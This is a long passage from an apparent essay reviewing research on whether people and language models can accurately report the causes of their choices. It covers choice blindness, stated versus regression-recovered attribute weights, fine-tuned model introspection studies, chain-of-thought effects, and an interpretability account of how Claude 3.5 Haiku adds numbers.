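Participants were accurate about what influenced their judgements of intelligence, as Nisbett and Wilson expected, because people broadly agree about what should count as evidence of it. But the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between their guesses and the real effects. Neither group did well on the other three judgements.

This led Nisbett and Wilson to propose a stricter test of awareness. Psychologists had counted people as aware of an influence if they reported it correctly. Under the proposed test, people count as aware only if their reports are more accurate than those of observers who have been told about the situation. This tests for *privileged access*, meaning information about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

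However, Adair and Spinner argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that the similarity between participants and observers can't show whether participants have access to their own processes. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways, as when one knows it is raining because she is standing in the rain and another because he has read the forecast. The intelligence ratings are therefore poor evidence against access, since participants who could observe the real causes would also have agreed with accurate observers. The other ratings are better evidence because participants made much the same mistakes as the observers, which they should have avoided if they had known the real causes.

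Averages can also hide what individual participants know. Suppose that expecting to meet the applicant raised one participant's rating by two points and lowered another's by two, and that both reported this correctly. Their reports would average out to no effect. An observer who guessed "no effect" would match the average perfectly while knowing less than either of them. But this can't fully explain the errors about flexibility, because if every participant had been right about her own rating, the average would have been right too.

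The correlations are also less precise than they look, because each is based on only five pairs of averages, one for each fact. With so few pairs, a correlation usually has to be above about 0.88 to count as statistically significant. The agreement between participants and observers is impressive mainly because it appeared in all four judgements.

### Reasons for a choice never made

Nisbett and Bellows could show that participants were wrong as a group, but not that any particular person was. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to show this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card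 trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

People noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of the 354 trials where the faces were switched. Including trials where they said only later that they had noticed something, they detected at most 26% of the switches. Detection was no better when the two faces looked less alike. The experimenters called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

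The effect extends beyond faces. In one experiment (Hall, 2010), people chose between tastes or smells, and the experimenters secretly switched the contents of the sample containers. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

People may have noticed but been too embarrassed to say so. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled this out. Participants had several chances to admit suspicions, and some did, although an interview can't completely rule out embarrassment.

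Some people explained their choice by pointing to something that only the rejected face had. Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the experiment in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006). One man said he had chosen a woman because he loved blondes, which can't have been his reason because the woman he had chosen had dark hair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people gave such explanations in 13% of the cases where they had missed the switch.

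Other explanations were vaguer, such as a remark about a nice nose, which could apply to either face. Johansson and colleagues labelled many of these as confabulation too, although they couldn't tell which face had prompted them. A few people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. One held a photograph of a solemn woman and said she had chosen her because the woman was smiling. These people had kept some memory of the real choice even though they hadn't noticed the switch.

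Johansson and colleagues also compared explanations of switched and unswitched photographs and found no difference in how certain, detailed or emotional they were. IAI's *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain* concludes that people improvise such justifications when asked. But the comparison shows only that the two kinds of explanation were equally plausible. In both cases, people may have looked at the photograph and said what they liked about it. When the photograph was the one they had chosen, the features they liked may well have been the ones that had attracted them a moment earlier, so their explanations could still have been accurate.

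### Helping people recall a choice

If people describe whatever photograph they are holding, they might do better without one. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested this with 30 people. As before, participants made 15 choices and the experimenter switched three photographs. After two of the switches, participants looked at the photograph and explained their choice. After the third, the photograph stayed face down while an interviewer helped them recall the choice.

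The interviewer asked participants to picture the two faces again and describe what they had done, such as which face they looked at first and what they looked at next. She never asked why. If they began to generalise or give reasons, she brought them back to the moment of choosing. The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, and then participants turned over the photograph.

| | Noticed at once | Noticed later | Never noticed |
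|---|---|---|---|
| With guided recall | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Without guided recall | 5 | 11 | 32 |

People detected 80% of the switches after guided recall, compared with 33% without it. The 33% is close to what Johansson and colleagues had found when people could take as long as they liked to choose. The effect of guided recall is impressive because people had much longer to forget the faces. But even after thinking about their choice for at least 15 minutes, only about a third of them objected as soon as they saw the wrong photograph. Most of the others who noticed did so only when the experimenter questioned them at the end or revealed the trick.

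The interviewer knew which photographs were switched and might have encouraged people to be suspicious. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that they checked the recordings to make sure she hadn't given away anything about the faces, and that a second experimenter would have changed the conditions of the card trick. These are reasonable answers, but an independent interviewer would have been better.

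Recognising the wrong photograph shows that a person remembered the face she chose, but she can remember it perfectly and still be wrong about what drew her to it. Petitmengin and colleagues nevertheless take the high rate of detection as evidence that people's descriptions of how they chose were reliable. They also mention a better test, which is to record people's eye movements and check whether someone who says she started with the left-hand face really did.

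Another useful comparison would have people picture the faces for half an hour without discussing how they chose. If they detected just as many switches, the improvement would have come from rehearsing the faces.

### Forgotten reasons and unusual tasks

Guided recall is relevant to an old objection to Nisbett and Wilson, that a person might be able to observe how she is deciding but forget it within seconds. Her later report would then be wrong even though she had access to the process at the time. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar objection, that sceptics have confused introspection with retrospection. It also argues that the stocking study was about the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the deciding itself.

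Nisbett and Wilson had partly anticipated this. They usually questioned people within seconds or minutes of a response, but they conceded that their studies couldn't show that people are never accurate. They thought interrupting people during a decision, or training them to observe it, might give different results. They claimed only that whatever access people have to their mental processes isn't enough to answer such questions accurately, even seconds later.

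This weaker claim is enough to cast doubt on self-explanations. A shopper might accurately describe comparing two pairs of stockings without knowing why she chose one, and then wrongly credit the quality of the weave. The experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues suggests that people may also have memories of a choice that they don't consult when simply asked why they made it.

It is also hard to know how often everyday explanations are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson said they chose situations largely because they expected participants to make mistakes. Experiments with implausible causes are a good test of whether people can detect real causes, since people could correctly guess a plausible cause without detecting it. But such experiments are a bad way to estimate how often people's explanations are right.

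Nisbett and Wilson replied that they had been bad at picking such situations. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many of the things they expected to have no effect did. They discovered the effect of position by accident, while testing whether the smell of clothes affected people's choices. This makes deliberate selection less of a problem, but their few situations still can't represent everyday life. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) reports more recent experiments in which people choosing between options with several features were often highly accurate about how they chose, and more so than informed observers.

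Researchers still disagree about unnoticed influences. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree with Newell and Shanks that poor measures of awareness have weakened the evidence, but think it is stronger than Newell and Shanks suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that psychologists and philosophers now tend to agree with Nisbett and Wilson at least that any advantage people have over observers in judging what influenced them is smaller than most non-psychologists assume.

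### Explaining an act and justifying it

"Why did you choose her?" can be a request for an explanation (what caused the choice) or a justification (what reasons support it). People can mix the two up without being dishonest. Petitmengin and colleagues think that people who get no help recalling a choice mostly justify it, using whatever is in front of them.

The man who said he loved blondes may have been telling the truth about his tastes. If so, he had a good reason to prefer the photograph in his hand, and he might have stood by it even after learning about the trick. His answer would justify preferring that photograph, but it does not explain his earlier choice, because he had chosen someone else.

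An explanation can also be accurate without justifying the opinion it explains. A shopper who said "I took the last pair I looked at" might have been explaining her choice accurately, but she would hardly have justified her opinion that the pair was the best quality.

This ambiguity can excuse some of the answers in these experiments. Someone who hears "why" as a request for a justification, and gives one, hasn't made a mistake about causes. But the ambiguity doesn't excuse people who said "I chose her because she had dark hair" about a choice they never made, since this is a claim about the past. It also does little to excuse Nisbett and Bellows's participants, because the experimenters asked them directly how each fact had influenced their judgements.

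A justification can be useful even when it fails as an explanation. Suppose a cyclist says she took a bend wide to see farther round it, but she actually did so because she was going fast, and she never thought about the view. Her reason may still be sound advice. But believing it would mislead a coach who wanted to change how she rides, because a better view might not change her line.

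## Comparing stated weights with weights recovered from choices

Nisbett and Bellows's participants each judged only one job applicant, so nobody could check a single person's account against her own behaviour. If a person makes a hundred similar decisions, an experimenter can work out how much each feature influenced her decisions and compare this with how much she says it did, which gives a numerical measure of how faithful her self-explanation is.

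### How choices reveal weights

Suppose a woman is choosing between flats that differ in rent, light and commute. She may act as though she scores each flat on each of these attributes, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The total is the flat's *utility*:

U(x) = Σ *wᵢ* × (*xᵢ* − min*ᵢ*) / (max*ᵢ* − min*ᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the flat's value on attribute *i*, such as a commute of 35 minutes, and *wᵢ* is that attribute's weight. The lowest and highest values on offer are min*ᵢ* and max*ᵢ*, so the fraction converts every attribute to a score from 0 to 1. Most people want lower rent and a shorter commute, so those weights would normally be negative. To keep the example simple, the scores below are reversed for these two, so the lowest rent and the shortest commute score 1.

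Suppose her weights are 0.6 for rent, 0.3 for light and 0.1 for commute. Flat A is cheap but dark, and scores 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 on these, for a utility of 0.59. Flat B is more expensive but brighter, and scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, for a utility of 0.56. She should narrowly prefer A.

An experimenter who doesn't know her weights must infer them from her choices. If she picks A, a lead of 0.4 on rent was worth more to her than a lead of 0.7 on light, so rent must weigh at least 1.75 times as much as light. In another pair, the cheaper flat leads by 0.3 on rent and again trails by 0.7 on light. If she picks the brighter flat, rent weighs at most 2.33 times as much. Her actual ratio of 2 falls within this range, and her choices between further pairs would narrow it.

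Real choices are less consistent than this, so researchers use logistic regression, which finds the weights that make her actual choices most probable. It assumes that

log(P(A) / P(B)) = *k* × (U(A) − U(B))

where P(A) is the probability that she picks A and *k* is how consistently she follows her weights. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling *k*, so her choices reveal only how large the weights are relative to each other.

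This is a counterfactual test of several features at once. It works best when the experimenter invents the flats and varies each attribute independently. If every cheap flat were also dark, no number of choices would show whether she was seeking low rent or avoiding light.

### Scoring a report

The experimenter then asks how much weight she gave each attribute and correlates her answers with the recovered weights. The table shows three reports she might give.

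| | Rent | Light | Commute | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights her choices reveal | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Report 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Report 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| Report 3 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

Report 1 gets the order right and the sizes nearly right. Report 2 ranks commute as the most important attribute when it was the least. Report 3 also has a correlation of 1.00, although it implies that she cared about all three attributes almost equally, when rent counted six times as much as commute. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights or how far apart they are. The average error, which is the average gap between the stated and recovered weights, shows the mismatch.

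A report's weights can correlate almost perfectly with the recovered weights and still predict the wrong choice. With the weights in Report 1, flat A has a utility of 0.56 and flat B 0.57, so a reader relying on them would wrongly expect her to take B.

Strong correlations based on only a few attributes also often arise by chance. Two unrelated sets of three random numbers correlate above 0.8 or below −0.8 about 40% of the time, compared with about 1% for sets of nine.

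Errors in the recovered weights can also lower the score. If the recovered weights correlate with her real weights at only 0.5, a perfectly accurate report will also score only 0.5. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they want from AI responses with what they reward, reports stable differences between people, but the weights recovered for any one person did not reproduce well from one conversation to another. In such cases, a low score may come from errors in the regression rather than in the person's report.

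Finally, the score covers only the attributes on the experimenter's list. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers might have scored well on price, colour and knit, but the score would not have shown that position mattered unless the experimenter had listed position too.

### Doctors who misjudge their own prescribing

Psychologists have compared stated and recovered weights since the 1960s. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) point out that the early studies often required more than 100 judgements from each person, which may have tired people and pushed them towards simpler rules than they would normally use. Cash and Oppenheimer's method needs only 14 choices, each between three homes, because it uses a statistical model that estimates one person's weights from little data. They warn against averaging across people instead of estimating each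 person's weights, because individual errors cancel out and the group looks more accurate than its members.

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues had family doctors rate 130 imaginary patients for cholesterol-lowering drugs. The patients varied on 13 cues, such as cholesterol level and other risk factors for heart disease. The researchers compared the policies recovered from these ratings with the policies the doctors stated. According to Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, doctors tended to overrate the importance of certain cues, and what they said matched the information they chose to look at better than the information they used. For instance, a doctor might call smoking important because she always checks whether a patient smokes, even though the answer rarely changes what she prescribes.

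Harries rejected the idea that the doctors only appeared to lack insight because the regression misdescribed their thinking. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own policy from a set that included other doctors' policies. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had recovered from their decisions.

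### Choosing homes and films

Older studies usually assumed that everyone weighs up all the attributes and adds them together. Many people take shortcuts instead, and if the model of how they choose is wrong, a correct report can look mistaken. For *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson, Kober and Crockett allowed for three shortcuts:

- going by a single attribute, such as rent, and ignoring the rest;
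- giving equal weight to every attribute that matters at all;
- noting which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much.

Some of these can be combined, which gives six models of how people choose, including the full weighing-up. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and estimated how probable each model was, penalizing those flexible enough to fit almost anything. They averaged the recovered weights across the six, giving more probable models more weight. Only 40% of people seemed to use the full weighing-up. To check the procedure, they ran it on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

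They ran five studies with 1,144 people in the final samples. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes each. Two of these used imaginary rental homes. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said which shortcuts they had used.

The correlation between a person's stated and recovered weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, and could score 1.00 by naming it. Without them and the people in the film study who also relied on one attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with 17% expected by chance.

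Individual scores ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this spread is noise, since each score rests on only nine attributes. Neither reasoning ability, experience of choosing homes or films, nor people's own ratings of how well they understood themselves reliably predicted who would be accurate.

These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average guess was 0.44, only three of them guessed as high as 0.80, and senior faculty guessed lowest, at 0.32. The decision scientists were much more accurate about the shortcuts. They predicted that 36% of people would report them all correctly, and the actual figures were 35% and 36%.

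The other two studies tested whether people knew more than an onlooker could. Each observer watched all 100 choices by one earlier participant, clicked the same options, and then reported that person's weights and shortcuts. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy, but their average correlation was still lower than the original participants'. It was about 0.63 for homes, a drop of 0.17, and about 0.32 for films, a drop of 0.25.

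This is better evidence for privileged access than Nisbett and Wilson's experiments were against it, at least for this kind of choice, because their observers had only a description of the situation, whereas Morris and colleagues' observers had seen every choice. But the participants might still have relied on beliefs about themselves that observers didn't share. Someone who knows she hates small homes could base her report on that without remembering how she chose. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, partly because observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they watched. But age and background are poor guides to whether someone hates small homes, so this result rules out only some of people's beliefs about themselves as an explanation.

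### Why homes are easier to explain than bends

A weight is much like the gain of a skilled movement, so these participants' success suggests that people can sometimes report how strongly they respond to something, not only what they were trying to do. But a cyclist would face several extra difficulties in reporting the gain of her steering.

A table on the screen described the attributes of the homes in words, and the experimenters listed them again when they asked for the weights, so people didn't have to think of them unprompted. A cyclist has no such table showing her speed and the curvature of the lane. If someone gave her one afterwards, she might recognise the names of things she had responded to without knowing how much each had mattered.

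People also had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the instructions told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. They had plenty of time to adopt a rule such as "take the bigger kitchen" and repeat it to themselves, and people are good at reporting plans they have adopted. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that repeated, low-stakes choices may have encouraged simple strategies, although people who used more complex ones were still fairly accurate. A rider in a bend, by contrast, has to adjust the handlebar continuously and may be out of the bend before she could put any one adjustment into words.

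They also suspect that people have less access to the finer details of how they choose, such as how evidence for each option builds up until they pick one. These details are closer to what a coach would want to know about steering, where timing matters as much as the result. The high correlations therefore give little reason to expect similarly accurate reports from a cyclist, or even from someone choosing a home by walking round it, with no table listing light as a factor.

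### Giving a language model hidden preferences

Researchers can only estimate the real weights behind a person's choices, but they can set the weights behind a language model's choices by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024.

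The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condominiums. They drew five random weights from −100 to 100 for each character and used them to work out which of two options the character would choose. They trained the models on 50 such choices per character, without stating the weights. When the models then made new choices for the same characters, the weights recovered by regression correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

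The researchers next asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They put each question in a separate conversation so the models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices. The stated weights correlated with the recovered weights at 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Without the fine-tuning, the models scored only 0.10 and −0.01 on the same questions.

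Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights. They gave them the correct weights for half the characters as examples and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Training on reports also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had never set, so the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what someone like Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. For these characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

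Part of this improvement may have come from learning how to use the scale. A model that strongly avoids high prices might at first report a weight of 80 for price, meaning that price matters a lot, when the regression gives −80. Learning to include the minus sign would raise its score on any character without giving it new information about its choices.

Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' scores with the 0.80 that people reached in the first home-rental study. The comparison is rough because the human figure is an average of separate correlations for each person, while each model's figure is a single correlation across all the characters' weights.

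### When a report and a regression disagree

When a model disagrees with a regression about its weights, there may be more reason to believe the model if it was given no hidden preferences, since nobody set the true weights. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested this with four families of models. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that had mattered most.

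A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of the new ones, but its top attribute matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred when the two strongest attributes had contributed almost equally to the choice. The mismatch rate was 42% in those cases, compared with 11% when one attribute was clearly ahead.

To find out which was right, Freedman and Toni removed the information about one attribute at a time in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the attribute the regression picked changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The regression was therefore better at identifying what affected the choice, though the models' answers were far from arbitrary. In a version where one attribute was the thickness of the border on a drug's label, the models almost never named it.

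### Accurate but ungrounded reports

Even a perfect correlation between stated and recovered weights would not show what caused a report. A report is *grounded* if the internal state that drives the behaviour also causes the report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) states this as the condition that changing the property a report describes would change the report.

A report can be true without meeting this condition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a "transformer-based language model" (transformers are the usual design for such models). The model may produce this phrase only because it appeared in its training, rather than because it has inspected its own design. People can also be right without introspecting. The cyclist couldn't remember braking but correctly inferred that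 she had slowed for the wet road.

When Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned their models to have different preferences, the models' reports changed too. This doesn't show that the reports were grounded in the preferences, because fine-tuning could have given the model a preference for low ceilings and, independently, a stored fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call this problem *causal bypassing*, in which training changes the report without going through the preference.

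They illustrate it with a model trained to take risks. If the model had also stored the fact "I am risk-seeking", it would keep saying so even if its preference for risk disappeared. A grounded report would change with the preference. Grounding therefore matters to anyone who wants to rely on a report in situations the training didn't cover, where a stored fact may no longer be true.

### Learning to choose before learning to report

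In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for grounding inside the model. They again trained models on choices by 100 characters with random weights, this time using Qwen3 models, whose internals researchers can examine and alter. They left the original model unchanged and trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts what the model does.

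The models received no training on reports of their weights. After 1,000 training steps, the largest model (32 billion parameters) already chose well, and the weights recovered from its choices correlated with the assigned weights at 0.82. But the weights it stated correlated with the recovered weights at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlation for its choices had risen slightly, to 0.92, and the correlation for its reports had risen to 0.83.

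Before any training, all but the smallest model already reported their weights more faithfully than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training on random preferences changed the choices without a matching change in the reports, and only the largest model's reports became faithful again. Two of the smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to choose well but ended up with negative correlations between stated and recovered weights, which Atkinson and colleagues could not explain.

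Atkinson and colleagues switched off parts of the largest model's adapter to see what had changed in the model. The model processes text through 64 layers, each working on the output of the one before. Removing the adapter from successive layers affected the step-3,000 model 5 or 6 layers earlier than the step-1,000 model, so the preferences had evidently moved to earlier layers. They suggest that the model could already put information into words, but only if the information was available early enough.

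They tested this by controlling where a smaller model could store its preferences. When they trained all 40 layers of this model, Qwen3-14B, its reports were not faithful. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more faithful. Training only later layers did not produce this improvement, which suggests that the location mattered and not just the smaller amount of training. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between steps 1,000 and 3,000, because many other things could have changed between those steps.

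Finally, they asked whether a model uses the same components to choose and to report. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. One adapter in each pair ran on top of the step-1,000 model, and the other on top of the step-3,000 model. Both chose well, but only the adapter on the later model reported faithfully. For each adapter, they estimated how much every component contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two sets of estimates using *cosine similarity*, where 1 means that the components matter in the same proportions for both tasks and 0 means that the two patterns are unrelated.

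The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful group, both choosing and reporting relied most on layer 38. In the unfaithful group, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49, which comes too late to affect layer 38. As a further check, the researchers kept only the components most important for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task survived. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the unfaithful ones to preserve the same share of the effect.

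This supports the idea that the faithful reports were grounded, and people can apply the measure without understanding the reports. But they can't yet use it to certify a particular model, because the two groups' scores overlapped. All the faithful adapters also ran on the later model and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier one, so some of the difference may come from other effects of the extra training. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within the step-1,000 model, similarity was only weakly related to how faithfully the model reported on each (correlation 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38).

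The setting is also narrow, since the preferences were simple weighted sums of five attributes and most of the experiments used one family of models. In Google's Gemma 4 models, reporting either improved along with choosing or stayed poor, so there was no delay like the one seen in Qwen3. The Qwen3 result also depended on how the researchers asked. When they let the 32-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning before answering, its reports stayed fairly faithful throughout training, although they tried this with only one training run. Perhaps working through the example in writing helped it identify what it favoured, much as Liu and colleagues' typists learned where the keys were by typing.

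A model can therefore learn an ability well before it can report it, and some models never learn to report it. If the same is true of people, a cyclist who steers well but can't explain how may never have been able to, as Logan concluded about typists and their keyboards. With extra practice, the largest Qwen3 model's reports improved long after its choices had become good, whereas Beilock and Carr's "expertise-induced amnesia" implies that golfers' reports get worse with practice.

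## What happens when a language model explains itself

A language model produces each new word, or part of a word, from all the text so far. If it explains itself before it answers, the explanation becomes part of that text and can make the answer better or worse. An explanation written afterwards can't have affected the answer. It comes from a new computation on the conversation, which now includes the answer, and this computation may recover nothing about how the model produced the answer.

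The two computations are partly connected. Some parts of a model carry information from earlier words to later ones, so an explanation can draw on intermediate results as well as on the text. But the early layers working on a new word can use what the late layers did with previous words only through the words those layers produced. Atkinson and colleagues found signs of this obstacle in the Qwen3 models that chose well but reported badly.

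Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, even if the explanation comes second. If the prompt is "answer, then say why", the model already has the request for reasons in its input when it answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which such requests made models less accurate. An experimenter can avoid this by asking for the explanation only after the model has answered.

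### When reasoning first makes the answer worse

Chain of thought usually helps models with mathematics and logic. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where it hurts performance. They took six tasks from psychology on which thinking in words makes people do worse, built much larger versions, and tested leading models of the time with and without chain of thought.

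One task used artificial grammars, which are sets of rules about which letters may follow which. The model saw 15 strings of letters that obeyed a grammar and had to say whether a new string obeyed it too. Half of the new strings did and half had one letter changed, so guessing would score 50%. Over 4,400 of these problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered at once and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Reasoning reduced accuracy less for most of the other models, and not at all for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest gap was on one set of 440 problems, where GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering at once and o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.7%. But these are different models, so the reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

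In another task, models saw a photograph of a face and had to find the same person among five photographs. All the faces fitted the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair. All six models did worse with chain of thought, although for one the drop could easily have been chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. This looks like verbal overshadowing, but the cause must be different, because the models still had the first photograph in their input when they chose, whereas the people who described a bank robber had only their memory of him.

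The clearest result came from a task in which models learned to sort ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess. One feature gave the right class for about eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could get them all right by remembering which plate went with which class. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get every vehicle right when it answered at once, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it often hadn't succeeded by the fifteenth and last pass, and its accuracy stayed at about eight out of ten, which is what the one-feature rule would give. When Liu and colleagues firmly told models to match the licence plates, chain of thought no longer hurt performance.

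So reasoning in words led the model to a general rule, which it then followed, but didn't remove its ability to learn the list. A chain of thought that stated this rule would be faithful to the answers that came after it, but would misdescribe how the same model sorts vehicles when it answers immediately.

The other three tasks gave mixed results. Chain of thought greatly improved GPT-4o's ability to spot contradictions, raising its accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences. It made no reliable difference to judgements about tilting glasses of water. It mostly helped models choose the best of four flats from a long list of features, probably because a model can reread the list while a person has to remember it.

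Psychology therefore predicted the harm in three of the six tasks. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from earlier research and concluded that their method finds harm far more often than picking tasks at random would. The comparison somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and so aren't independent. Liu and colleagues don't claim that models and people fail for the same reasons.

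### Results from 2026

The models in that study are now out of date. Many newer ones have a thinking mode that experimenters can switch on and off, which allows a fairer comparison than the one between o1-preview and GPT-4o. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on tasks that test how well models handle individual letters. Qwen3.6-27B correctly judged whether a string reads the same backwards 95.2% of the time with thinking off and 88.6% with thinking on. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on the tasks it already did well. DeepSeek-R1-32B seemed to benefit on several tasks, but the "off" setting didn't stop it from reasoning in this experiment, so its results are weak evidence that thinking helps.

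In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about images, cut off the written reasoning after each step, and added a sentence that forced the model to answer immediately. This showed when the model could first give the right answer and whether it kept that answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers for three combinations of model and test.

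| | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL, mathematics with diagrams (MathVerse) | 26.2 | 52.8 | 68.5 |
| R1-VL, understanding diagrams (AI2D) | 79.6 | 80.3 | 88.1 |
| ThinkLite-VL, multiple-choice questions (VMCBench) | 75.7 | 75.1 | 84.3 |

Reasoning doubled the score on the mathematics problems but barely changed the scores on the other two tests. On all three, the model sometimes reached the right answer, then continued reasoning and changed to a wrong one. The last column exaggerates how often this happened, because nobody could stop the model at the right moment without knowing the answer, and a lucky guess partway through counts as a success. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost right answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses are more likely. This is good reason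 to think luck isn't the whole explanation, although the open questions may also have been harder.

Other papers from 2026 also report that the effect of reasoning depends on the task. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means, where the literal reading is a trap, but hurt on some trick questions where the first answer was right. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that got a calculation wrong in its written reasoning, but used a code tool and got it right when it didn't write out its reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research in which accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning got longer, and the best length was shorter for more capable models.

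Written reasoning can also change which considerations affect a choice. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that use chain of thought to choose between gambles almost always pick the one with the highest average payout. Without chain of thought, their choices are erratic and sometimes don't depend on the probabilities at all. A regression would give probability a large weight for the first set of choices but might give it hardly any for the second. To tell whether a model's explanation, such as "I multiplied each prize by its probability", is faithful, we need to know whether the model used chain of thought when it chose.

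All of this is reactivity, but a description affects a model only while it remains in the text the model is reading. A golfer who describes her putting may alter her memory of how to putt, and she takes that memory to the next hole. Writing a description doesn't change a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. (These are unrelated to the weights people give to rent or light.)

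### Adding 36 and 59

When the explanation comes after the answer, it can't spoil the answer, but it may have little to do with it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give a simple example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. Inside the model, they found two calculations running side by side:

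1. One estimated the size of the sum. It treated the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and got a result near 92.
2. The other worked out the last digit. It registered that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and that the sum must therefore end in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither calculation involves carrying a digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is how schools teach addition.

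The explanation was partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a 5, using something like the table of one-digit sums that children memorise. But the researchers couldn't find the carrying or the separate sum of the tens.

A single artificial neuron usually does several unrelated jobs, so to find the two calculations, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons. This network used 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at any moment. Many features respond to something a person can recognise. To see what a feature does in arithmetic, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced "95", and dropped the weak connections.

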